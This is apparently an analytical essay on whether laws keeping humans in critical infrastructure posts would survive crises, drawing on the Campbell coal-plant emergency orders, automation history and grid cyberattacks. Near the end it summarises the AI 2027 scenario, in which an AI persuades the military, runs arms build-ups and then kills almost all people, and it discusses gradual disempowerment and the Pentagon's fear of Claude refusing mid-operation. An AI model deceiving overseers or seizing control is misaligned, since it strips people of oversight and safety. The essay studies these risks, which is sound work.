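The J.H. Campbell plant stands near Lake Michigan and can generate 1,420 megawatts. In 2021 its main owner, Consumers Energy, announced that it would close the plant in 2025, about 15 years before the end of its design life. The company bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant to help replace it. Michigan's utility regulator approved the closure after a review, and so did the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in Michigan and 14 other states.

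On 23 May 2025, eight days before the plant was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Consumers Energy and MISO to keep it available for another 90 days. MISO had apparently not asked for the order.

By then the company had prepared to shut down. Today Headline's *States, enviro groups fight Trump plan to keep dirty…* reported that keeping Campbell and a similar plant in Pennsylvania open meant finding new fuel contracts, doing maintenance the owners had put off, and rehiring workers. Wright's order bound the company and the grid operator, not the workers, so the company had to persuade them to stay or come back.

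The Department of Energy has since cited the difficulty of replacing a crew as a reason to keep plants open. In *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), the Campbell renewal of 14 August, Wright wrote that a closed coal unit would probably be hard to restart, and listed employment, contracts and permits among the reasons. His reasoning supports protecting critical posts before the workers in them leave.

Campbell produced about 1.43 million megawatt-hours under the orders from January to May 2026, an average of 28% of its capacity. US coal plants emit roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the plant emitted about 1.4 million tonnes in those five months. The net increase in emissions was smaller, because gas plants and other sources would have had to supply much of the electricity if Campbell had closed.

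The plant has not earned enough to cover its costs. Consumers Energy put the net cost of obeying the orders at $259 million up to 30 June 2026, after $239 million in revenue from MISO's markets, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). Sales therefore covered slightly less than half of the total cost. UA.News' *US DOE issues seventh order keeping Michigan coal plant open* gives a later figure of $303 million up to 30 September, or about $610,000 a day.

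Customers will probably pay most of this through their electricity bills. Consumers Energy has asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, to let it recover the money, and it joined the court case to protect that claim. Recovery isn't certain, since on 1 October FERC rejected a cost-recovery plan for the Centralia plant in Washington state, which is also under orders, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

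Wright renewed the Campbell order in August and November 2025 and in February, May and August 2026. The repeated 90-day terms look like the ratchet that Higgs described, but an earlier case ended. From June 2017 to March 2019, the Department let two coal-fired units in Virginia run in violation of mercury limits until a new transmission line was ready. The line's completion gave that emergency a clear end point. The Department has described the shortage in Michigan as likely to last for years, so the Campbell orders have no comparable end point.

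### The department's reliability case

The Department argues that the Midwest is losing power plants faster than it can replace them. When it issued the first order, it cited a May 2025 assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid. NERC had found that MISO was at "elevated risk" of running short of reserves when demand was high or output low. MISO had also lost 1,575 megawatts of gas and coal capacity since the summer of 2024.

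Later evidence strengthened parts of this argument. In January 2026 NERC rated the MISO region at high risk of shortages over the next five years. FERC had approved a faster way to connect new plants to the region's grid, but those plants were at least three years from opening, and buyers of large gas turbines might have to wait up to seven years.

The Department cited data centers among its grounds for the orders. NERC and MISO warned that data centers were pushing up demand faster than new supply might arrive. In a July 2025 report, the Department projected that US demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030 and attributed 50 of those gigawatts to data centers. An April 2025 executive order on the grid had also mentioned AI data centers as a cause of rising demand.

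The July report estimated that the country would be short of power for 8.1 hours a year with the current system and 817 hours in 2030 if plants closed as planned. If no plants closed, the 2030 figure was about 270 hours. By these estimates, keeping old plants open would prevent about two thirds of the hours of shortage. The report also said the figures did not predict real blackouts, because grid operators would not let that much new demand connect without enough supply.

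The best practical evidence comes from Winter Storm Fern. On 24 January 2026, MISO issued a level 2 emergency alert, one step below the level at which it may have to cut off customers. According to T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Renews Emergency Order*, Campbell generated more than 650 megawatts every day before and during the storm, and Wright said coal plants had probably saved hundreds of lives.

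The plant ran, but MISO might have avoided outages without it by using other generators or asking large customers to cut their demand. Still, having another plant available during an alert had some value, and the Department can reasonably argue that it couldn't have reopened Campbell in time if the company had already dismantled it.

### Objections to the order

Opponents mainly objected that planners had already accounted for Campbell's closure. The NERC assessment that Wright cited also found that MISO had adequate resources for expected peaks, and MISO had bought enough capacity for the summer. Opponents could argue this without denying that the Midwest might run short of power in a few years.

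The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) adds that states and grid operators use NERC's assessments for planning. A finding that a 15-state region faces some risk doesn't identify which plant the region needs or show that an old coal plant is the best way to reduce the risk.

The orders could also make a shortage worse. Companies build plants partly because they expect tight supply to raise prices. If the government keeps old plants running at customers' expense, prices may stay lower and investors may build less. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, objected that the orders intruded on grid planning and markets. Utility regulators from several states in the region, including Indiana and Kentucky, warned that using emergency powers without a real crisis would make those powers less credible when one came.

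Some critics suspect that the Department's real aim is to help the coal industry. Michigan Public's *Michigan coal power plant, set to close more than a year ago* (2026) describes the orders as part of a wider effort by the administration to revive coal. The reliability concerns could still be valid, since an administration can want to help an industry and also be right that the grid needs it. But the wider effort makes it more important for someone outside the Department to check the evidence for an emergency.

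### What the appeals court decided

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first order in July 2025, and the case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would limit the secretary's power to declare an emergency. The government's lawyer answered that the secretary needed substantial evidence in proportion to the order, according to Inside Climate News. Some of the evidence the lawyer cited came from a report the Department produced after the first Campbell order.

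On 11 September 2026, a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel unanimously ruled against the Department of Energy in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Under Judge Pillard's opinion, an emergency must involve a risk of substantial harm from a shortage of electricity and require immediate action by the Department rather than by the states.

The court based this reading partly on the order of the clauses in section 202:

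- Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily through regional grids.
- Section 202(b) lets FERC order a company to connect to or trade power with others, but only if a state regulator or utility asks and the parties can have a hearing.
- Section 202(c) lets the Department act without either.

Because the Federal Power Act otherwise leaves the states to decide which plants to build and close, the judges concluded that Congress meant section 202(c) as a last resort. If the Department could use it for ordinary planning, the limits in the rest of the Act would have little effect.

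The Department doesn't have to wait for an outage. The court gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that could cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now. The Department could call that an emergency if it had reason to think the state couldn't or wouldn't act in time.

Campbell did not meet this test. The judges held that "the mere possibility" of a shortage, without details of its severity or likelihood, did not justify the order. The Department's later argument, that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, was even weaker because states and grid operators had time to deal with those risks. The court did not decide whether the Midwest will have enough electricity in 2030.

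### The seventh order

The ruling set aside only the order of May 2025, which had expired more than a year earlier. Challenges to four of the Campbell renewals were still pending when the court ruled, as were cases about other plants, which the court had put on hold until it decided this one, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). The ruling's reasoning is a precedent for future cases in the D.C. Circuit, where opponents can challenge any section 202(c) order.

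On 26 October the Department asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had wrongly required it to defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. On 18 November, Mehta (2026) reported in *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing* that Michigan and the environmental groups opposed the request. The court had not announced a decision by then, and either side could later ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

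The Department renewed its order for Centralia on the day of the ruling, and its orders for two plants in Indiana and one in Colorado within about two weeks, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). On 13 November it issued a seventh order for Campbell, which runs to 12 February 2027, more than 20 months after the plant's planned closing date. The Department cited the risk of winter shortages, as Michigan Public's *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms* (2026) reported.

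CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* goes too far legally in calling the new order defiance, because the court had struck down a different order and a request for rehearing normally delays a ruling's formal effect. But the Department's grounds for the new order had changed little. Although it had more evidence of tight supply after Winter Storm Fern, Michigan and MISO could still have kept the plant open themselves if they had thought the region needed it.

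Congress could narrow the power. One bill would let the Department delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency. Another would limit orders to emergencies that exist or will occur within six months, and would make every order expire after 90 days. The Department could still renew orders, so the 90-day limit alone would not have closed the Campbell plant.

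The Department had relied on the emergency clause, so neither the ruling nor the Campbell orders tested the wartime clause. Most of the court's reasoning concerned the meaning of "emergency", and a secretary acting during a war might not have to show that one exists. But the court described the limits it set as applying to all of section 202(c), so a challenger could argue that they also apply in wartime.

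If an order like this one suspended the requirement to staff certain posts, the operators could be gone for more than a year before a court blocked the order. The D.C. Circuit ruled almost 16 months after the first Campbell order, compared with eight weeks in the steel mill case of 1952.

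## Which crises bring automation and which bring manual control

Operators might keep their jobs even if a government suspended a law requiring their posts, because a plant could have no machine able to replace them, or only one that nobody trusted. One hypothesis is that the outcome depends on what the crisis disrupts. Employers would turn to machines when workers were scarce or refused to work, but people would return to manual operation if they stopped trusting the systems that control the machines.

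In a war, the army can draft operators while enemy hackers attack the software that might do their work. Any test of the hypothesis also has to separate temporary cover, such as a manager working a striker's shift, from lasting replacement, which eliminates the job.

### Telephones and elevators

In April 1919 telephone operators across New England went on strike. The federal government had controlled the telephone system during the war, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson would neither discuss a new contract nor let the companies negotiate one, according to the history site Mass Moments. The companies couldn't run the switchboards without the operators, who won a raise within a week. That November the Bell System, the network run by AT&T, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, which let callers there connect their own local calls.

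The strike probably did not cause the switch to dial. Seven months was very little time to plan and build an automatic exchange, and the technology was already thirty years old. Its inventor, Almon Strowger, had offered it to Bell but got no reply, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Bell's managers valued operators' flexibility and disliked making customers do more of the work.

AT&T did not replace its last local operators with machines until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, the economists Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the links between switching calls and nearly everything else the company did. AT&T had to reorganize its business around the machines, which at first paid for themselves only in larger markets.

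Dial telephones permanently replaced operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that adopted dial at different times between 1920 and 1940 and traces individual operators through the census. After a city first converted to dial, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80%, according to the Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*. Younger women found other jobs, many of them clerical. But a decade later, women who had been operators when dial arrived were more likely than similar women to have a lower-paying job or no job.

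Dial service also weakened later strikes. When more than 300,000 telephone workers walked out in April 1947, people with dial telephones could still make local calls. The strike mainly disrupted long-distance and other calls that needed an operator.

Otis engineers finished an automatic control system for groups of elevators in early 1925, as Gray recounts in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Popular histories nonetheless often credit a strike with ending the elevator operator's job. Gizmodo, for example, presents New York's 1945 elevator strike as the turning point for driverless elevators. The strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes, but New York still had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, by their union's count. The strike may have persuaded some owners to automate, but automation could also save them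 an operator's wages every year, whether or not anyone went on strike.

The operators' unions defended the job on safety grounds. In a 1953 newspaper article in the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old clippings about new technology, a union president told tenants that operators deterred assaults and robberies and that automatic elevators wouldn't lower anyone's rent. A law on required posts would rest on a similar argument, that the person in the post provides protection even when a machine can do the task. In the elevator trade, the savings on wages outweighed that argument.

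### Air traffic control after 1981

On 3 August 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 US air traffic controllers walked out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*. The strike was illegal, and President Reagan dismissed the controllers who did not return within two days.

The FAA kept planes flying with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute*. The NTSB found that the system could handle 75 to 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike with this smaller workforce. The FAA immediately began training replacements, some of whom had been on its waiting list for two years. It lifted the last special restrictions on traffic by spring 1984, according to *The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) Strike* (2012).

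The government also promised to modernize the system, at an estimated cost of almost $16 billion, according to *Air Traffic Controller Strike*. The FAA was already preparing this plan when the strike began, but the strike made it more urgent. The plan's most ambitious part, a new generation of controllers' workstations and software, ran so late and so far over budget that the FAA canceled or cut back much of it in 1994.

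The 1981 air traffic controllers' strike gave the government a strong reason to automate, but engineers had no system that could take over the work, so the strikers were permanently replaced by other controllers. People still direct air traffic, and in 2025 a shortage of controllers again made the FAA cut flights.

### Evidence from farms, recessions and epidemics

A labor shortage changed American farms much faster. At the end of 1964 the United States closed the bracero program, which at its height had brought in more than 400,000 Mexican farm workers a year. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) compared states that had relied heavily on these workers with states that had not. They found that farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers, and concluded that farmers had adapted by using more machines and changing their crops.

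Machines harvested hardly any of California's canning tomatoes before the program ended, but nearly all of them by the end of the decade. University researchers had spent more than ten years developing the harvester and a tomato tough enough for it, so the machine was almost ready when the labor shortage came.

Recessions fit the hypothesis less well, because they leave employers with too many applicants rather than too few. Yet Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu (2020) found that since the mid-1980s, around nine tenths of US job losses in routine occupations, such as assembly and bookkeeping, happened during or close to a recession. A firm that has already laid people off doesn't have to dismiss them in order to reorganize.

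Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) examined online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. In the cities the Great Recession hit hardest, employers became about 5 percentage points more likely to specify education or experience than in the cities it hit least. The difference lasted through 2015 and was larger where firms had invested more in equipment, so employers being choosier when many people want a job may not fully explain it.

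The pattern may be mainly American. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) studied 71 recessions in 17 other developed countries and found that industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did not recover jobs more slowly than others in recent decades.

Epidemics can both keep people from working and cause a recession. Tahsin Saadi Sedik and Jiae Yoo (2021), at the International Monetary Fund, found that robot adoption sped up after outbreaks such as SARS in 2003 and swine flu in 2009, especially where many people fell ill and the economy shrank sharply. But the swine flu pandemic coincided with the aftermath of the financial crisis, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the recession.

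Evidence that COVID-19 had the same effect is weak. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025*, factories worldwide installed about 390,000 industrial robots in 2020 and 526,000 in 2021. Annual installations stayed between 540,000 and 555,000 through 2024. The 2021 increase may include orders that firms had postponed in 2020, and by 2024 China accounted for more than half of all installations. In the United States, where employers complained of labor shortages, installations fell in both 2023 and 2024. These counts exclude software and most service robots. Some electricity companies responded to the pandemic by housing control room operators on site, even though the control rooms already had a good deal of automation.

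### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

The other half of the hypothesis concerns crises in which people lose control of their machines. On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers used employees' passwords, stolen months earlier, to take over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Operators watched cursors move across their screens as the hackers opened circuit breakers at one substation after another. About 225,000 customers lost power.

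Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the number of substations at more than 50. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from a security training institute and the North American electricity industry's threat-sharing center, gives a count of at least 27 but describes that figure as too low.

The attackers had also prepared for the companies' response. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so dispatchers couldn't close the breakers remotely even if they regained their computers. They wiped hard drives, cut backup power to some equipment and flooded a call center with thousands of calls.

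Crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual control and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations but reconnected 80,000 customers in about three and a half hours.

Manual operation lasted much longer than the blackout. More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, reported that the companies could not trust their networks enough to return to normal. The attackers had also permanently disabled many of the devices that made remote control possible, and either problem would have kept crews at the substations.

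The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in its alert on the attack that the companies were still running "under constrained operations" after the power returned. Without a working control system, dispatchers could see less of the grid and depended on crews to report what was happening.

### Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline

On 19 March 2019, the computers of the Norwegian aluminum producer Norsk Hydro were infected with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The company refused to pay and disconnected its plants from the network. Workers ran equipment by hand and filled orders from printed lists. Some retired employees came back because they remembered the older methods.

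Hydro's smelters kept producing metal with more manual labor, but the division that shapes aluminum into parts depended more on digital orders and settings, and at first ran at about half its normal output. Most of the division's plants were back to 70 or 80% within about a week, but the unit that made parts for buildings was still almost at a standstill. Hydro estimated its losses in the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner, roughly $65 to $75 million. This included lost sales as well as the extra labor, so it doesn't measure the cost of manual operation alone.

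Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, mostly stopped operating instead of switching to manual control. When ransomware hit its office computers on 7 May 2021, the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, although the attackers had not taken over its controls. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, gives the pipeline's length as 8,850 km and reports a week of fuel shortages.

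During the shutdown, Colonial ran one section, from North Carolina to Maryland, under manual control for a limited time to deliver fuel it already had in storage. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told Congress that many of the people who knew how to run the system by hand had retired or left. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, much of which the Justice Department later recovered. It began restarting the whole pipeline on 12 May. A year later, the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, partly because it judged that Colonial had planned inadequately for a manual shutdown and restart.

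So distrust of computers leads to manual control only where people can still provide it, and only temporarily. Norsk Hydro rebuilt its network, and Colonial went back to running its pipeline remotely. People had filled in for the machines, much as supervisors had filled in for controllers in 1981. Telephone operators and tomato pickers, by contrast, never got their old jobs back.

### Attacks and official advice in 2025 and 2026

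In September 2025, ransomware disabled check-in software that Collins Aerospace supplied to Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and other airports, and staff had to check passengers in by hand. This was so slow that Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. The planes could still fly, but the airport had too few desk staff to check passengers in as fast as the software had.

During the war with Iran, US agencies warned on 7 April 2026 that hackers linked to Iran were attacking industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, according to Akin Gump's *Iran Conflict Spurs CISA Warning for US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reports that the attacks mainly affected water and energy. A similar attack in November 2023 disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania.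 Workers switched to manual operation, and customers did not lose water.

Governments now advise companies to prepare for much longer disruptions. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate recommended that operators of critical infrastructure be able to isolate their most important control systems from all other networks for three months while still providing essential services. CISA announced its own version, also called CI Fortify, on 5 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), it directs companies to prepare for a conflict in which attackers target industrial controls while communications are failing. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA wants companies to plan for isolation lasting "weeks to months" and to practice switching to manual control in case isolation fails.

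In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its foreign partners published more detailed advice. A company should first identify customers that others depend on, such as military bases, and decide how much power or water they need. It should then plan to disconnect in stages. A power transmission company, for instance, might block remote workers first, then cut the links to its office network, and finally isolate its control systems completely. The agencies also recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together and keeping a printed copy of the plan.

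When a network is isolated, the computers inside it keep working, and people take over only the tasks that relied on outside connections. For example, a grid operator might have to telephone a neighboring grid to exchange figures that their computers normally share. The agencies acknowledge that isolated systems can miss security updates, and that companies with scattered sites may not be able to isolate all of them.

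CI Fortify sets no staffing minimum and, according to Crowell & Moring, isn't binding. The Australian Signals Directorate lists staffing levels among the factors that can prevent complete isolation, but a company could satisfy much of the advice with automation that runs entirely on site. A law meant to preserve human chokepoints would have to require manual drills and the staff to carry them out, as well as continued service.

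### Why the manual option disappears

Like airline pilots, operators who mostly watch an automatic system can lose the skills they need to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. After its older workers retire, a utility may have nobody left to teach or practice the manual procedures.

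Manual control also takes many people. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock takes 8,400 hours of work a week, or 210 people working 40 hours each. A company can manage with fewer if crews visit only the substations that need them, as in Ukraine, but customers then wait while crews travel. After the attack in Ukraine, SANS warned that companies that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. Automation saves money largely by reducing the field staff that such a recovery requires.

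Some equipment can't be run by hand. The inverters at a solar farm, for example, switch current thousands of times a second to produce power the grid can use. A technician can turn an inverter on or off but can't do the switching. Workers can turn a valve that has a handwheel or close an older circuit breaker at the substation, but as equipment like inverters replaces steam turbines and mechanical controls, a rule that requires a person on site preserves less and less ability to run the plant without software.

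A company can slow these losses by paying for drills, spare parts and manual controls it hopes never to need. This spending looks wasteful in years without a crisis, and a regulator concerned only with accidents may have no reason to require it.

### Cases that break the pattern

Strikes can prevent automation as well as provoke it. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers shut ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They returned to work after agreeing on a large raise, then negotiated over machinery. The six-year contract they approved in February 2025 kept a ban on fully automated equipment and tied new semi-automated cranes to additional jobs. The employers wanted automation, but the dockworkers could shut the ports before the machines arrived. The contract resembles a law requiring that certain posts be staffed, except that the two sides can agree to drop its protections when it expires.

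Manual work can return because machines fail, not only because people lose trust in control systems. At Chernobyl, the robots broke down in the radiation, so the army sent soldiers.

War can also encourage automation even when control systems are under attack. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and its army increasingly uses remote-controlled ground vehicles to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. This fits the hypothesis that labor shortages encourage automation, although people still had to steer, load and repair the vehicles, so the soldiers were still needed but worked farther from the front.

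Radio jamming is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Both armies jam the signals that connect drones to their pilots, which makes remote control unreliable. If the hypothesis held, people would have taken more direct control. One response kept the pilot in control by replacing the radio link with a long fiber-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Another removed the pilot from the final seconds of the attack by using software that steers the drone to the target the pilot has chosen, without needing the link.

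A power company that could no longer trust the connection to its control room would have a similar choice. It could send operators to each site or install software that runs the site without outside instructions. The Ukrainian companies sent operators in 2015, when they had crews available but no such software. A company with capable software and few trained crews could respond to the same attack by automating further.

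## Would required human posts survive a crisis once AI can do the work?

A power company that wanted to automate further in a crisis might find that the law required people at the controls. It could then ask the government to suspend that law. The argument that the government would agree has four steps:

1. A crisis makes output and speed more valuable.
2. Governments relax rules that limit either one.
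3. A machine can now do the work, as it could not in the shell factories of 1915 or on much of the roof at Chernobyl in 1986.
4. The government can therefore remove the person, where earlier governments had to make people work longer or accept more danger.

None of the suspensions from the Munitions of War Act to the Campbell orders put an AI system in a post that a rule had reserved for a person. A less prominent waiver may have done so, but for now the argument that AI would replace people in required posts during a crisis relies on forecasts and fiction.

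### Forecasts of removal

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a fictional story as their best guess about the future. In the story, by 2028 an American AI system called Agent-5 far exceeds human experts and advises senior officials. It convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while Chinese systems make the same case about the US in Beijing. To arm faster, both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and "red tape is waived".

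People who have lost their jobs elsewhere move to the zones for high pay. They build factories, following instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. In 2030, the AI no longer needs people and kills almost all of them.

In the story, governments let new factories grow up in zones where the old rules don't apply. The story doesn't specify which rules count as red tape, and nobody orders operators out of an existing power station. A law requiring human posts could stay in force at every older plant and still lose its purpose once the zones could supply themselves.

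How soon that happened would depend on how fast the zones grew. *AI 2027* suggests their economy would double in about a year. A zone with 1% of a country's industry would need six to seven doublings to match the rest, which would take more than six years at that rate if the rest didn't grow. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, which would cut this to less than two months. They also suggest authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a build-up, which would give democracies a reason to drop rules that their rivals never had.

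People would probably still do some of the work at first. Davidson and MacAskill place human labor directed by AI before machines that can reproduce on their own. The interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* likewise gives unskilled workers coached by phone as a possible intermediate step. If that is right, the first emergency exemptions for AI would resemble the dilution of 1915, lifting the rules on workers' qualifications while people still did the work.

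Pressure to remove people can also arise in peacetime. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies with strict human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI decide, and that states relying on people for defense or economic development would fall behind other states. They add that labor law makes people expensive, because an employer must give workers a minimum wage and a safe workplace, and has almost no obligations to an AI system.

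They also expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. A plant could then ask for a waiver because it really couldn't find operators. They think that, at the extreme, states might see human judgment as a security risk and adopt "explicit policy decisions which remove humans from certain critical processes".

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A crisis can interrupt that progress as well as speed it up.

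### How much a government would gain

Crises don't always make governments want more output. The FAA cut flights when it was short of controllers, and Sellafield's managers shut down a plant when staff were isolating. Wars usually raise demand for electricity and munitions, but the number of people in a control room rarely limits supply. For example, a reactor at full power generates the same amount of electricity with no licensed operators present as it does with four.

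Keeping those four posts filled day and night takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 people working 40 hours each. A government that removed the posts would free about 17 workers per reactor and take the blame for any accident. At Zaporizhzhia, licensed specialists made up less than 2% of the prewar staff. A law that protected only control-room posts would keep very few workers from other wartime work.

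Reserving repairs, mining and construction for people would require far more workers, so the pressure to suspend such a law would be much greater. But AI would have to take over those same jobs before it could survive without people. Protecting only the posts that are easiest to protect would therefore not be enough to keep AI dependent on people.

The need for speed gives a government a better reason to remove people from required posts. Protective relays already disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second because no operator could react in time. If an enemy used AI to choose its cyberattacks, a defender that required a person to approve each countermeasure could lose its network. In *AI 2027*, the generals dislike taking people out of the loop but do it because they think China is about to overtake them.

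Governments also choose which rules to relax. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its staffing minimum in 2020, but no machine could safely replace the operators then, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would do if one could. If software made fewer mistakes than tired operators, a regulator could defend removing the operators as a safety measure. A law that kept sending soldiers onto the roof at Chernobyl would have been hard to defend if robots could have finished the job.

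### What might keep people in their posts

The time it takes to automate a plant would protect some posts. Skeptics of rapid automation expect factory construction and regulation to slow it down, as Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains. An emergency order can remove a regulation overnight, but the plant would still have to install and test the new controls. Japan's emergency radiation limit lasted nine months and the truckers' pandemic relief lasted 31 months, so many crises would end before a plant had finished converting.

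That protection is much weaker for a plant that already runs itself and has an operator only because the law requires one. Its owner could send the operator home the day the law is suspended. Such plants would become common if the law lasted for years, because a rule about who must be present doesn't stop an owner from automating everything else. Some wars, such as the one in Ukraine, which has gone on for almost five years, also last long enough for an owner to automate a plant that still needs its operators.

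The threat of cyberattack could push a government to keep crews who can work by hand, or to adopt software that runs each site without outside connections.

Workers and their unions would also resist, but once machines can replace them, they lose the kind of leverage the Betteshanger miners had. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken unions for this reason. American dockworkers won their ban on full automation while they could still close the ports, so the time to pass a law on required human posts is before machines can do the work.

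Officials may also want a person to hold responsible when something goes wrong. If software blacked out a city, a minister would have to explain who had trusted it. The nuclear rule that lets a crew depart from its license in an emergency makes a licensed senior operator or someone more senior responsible for that decision. But one supervisor in a distant office could be responsible for dozens of plants, and walking out wouldn't stop any of them. Officials might even prefer machines because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, an AI system under firm control wouldn't take bribes or challenge authority out of conviction.

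Courts might also block a suspension. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and an AI company tested how far judges would go when the government claimed it could not wait.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person deciding to. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The limit on weapons in effect required a human post, although a company had imposed it by contract.

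On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to drop the limits. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon threatened either to cut ties with the company and label it a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it adapt Claude to the military's needs. The label would let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude.

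It was unclear whether the Act allowed this. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said no government had used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thought the answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded, and argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI.

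Amodei didn't give in, and on 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. No order against Anthropic under the Defense Production Act is known to have followed, so the courts never had to decide whether the Act authorized one.

Anthropic challenged both designations and won one case. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, and she permanently blocked the designation before her. She found that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The statute in her case dealt with the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system.

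On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, that designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate software the government buys. The majority held that the Act can apply even if the supplier means no harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Department of War feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found this fear reasonable.

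The Department had skipped steps that the statute requires before such a designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges excused this as urgent, noting that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. A government that suspended a law on required human posts at the start of a war could also cite urgency to justify skipping a hearing.

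Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

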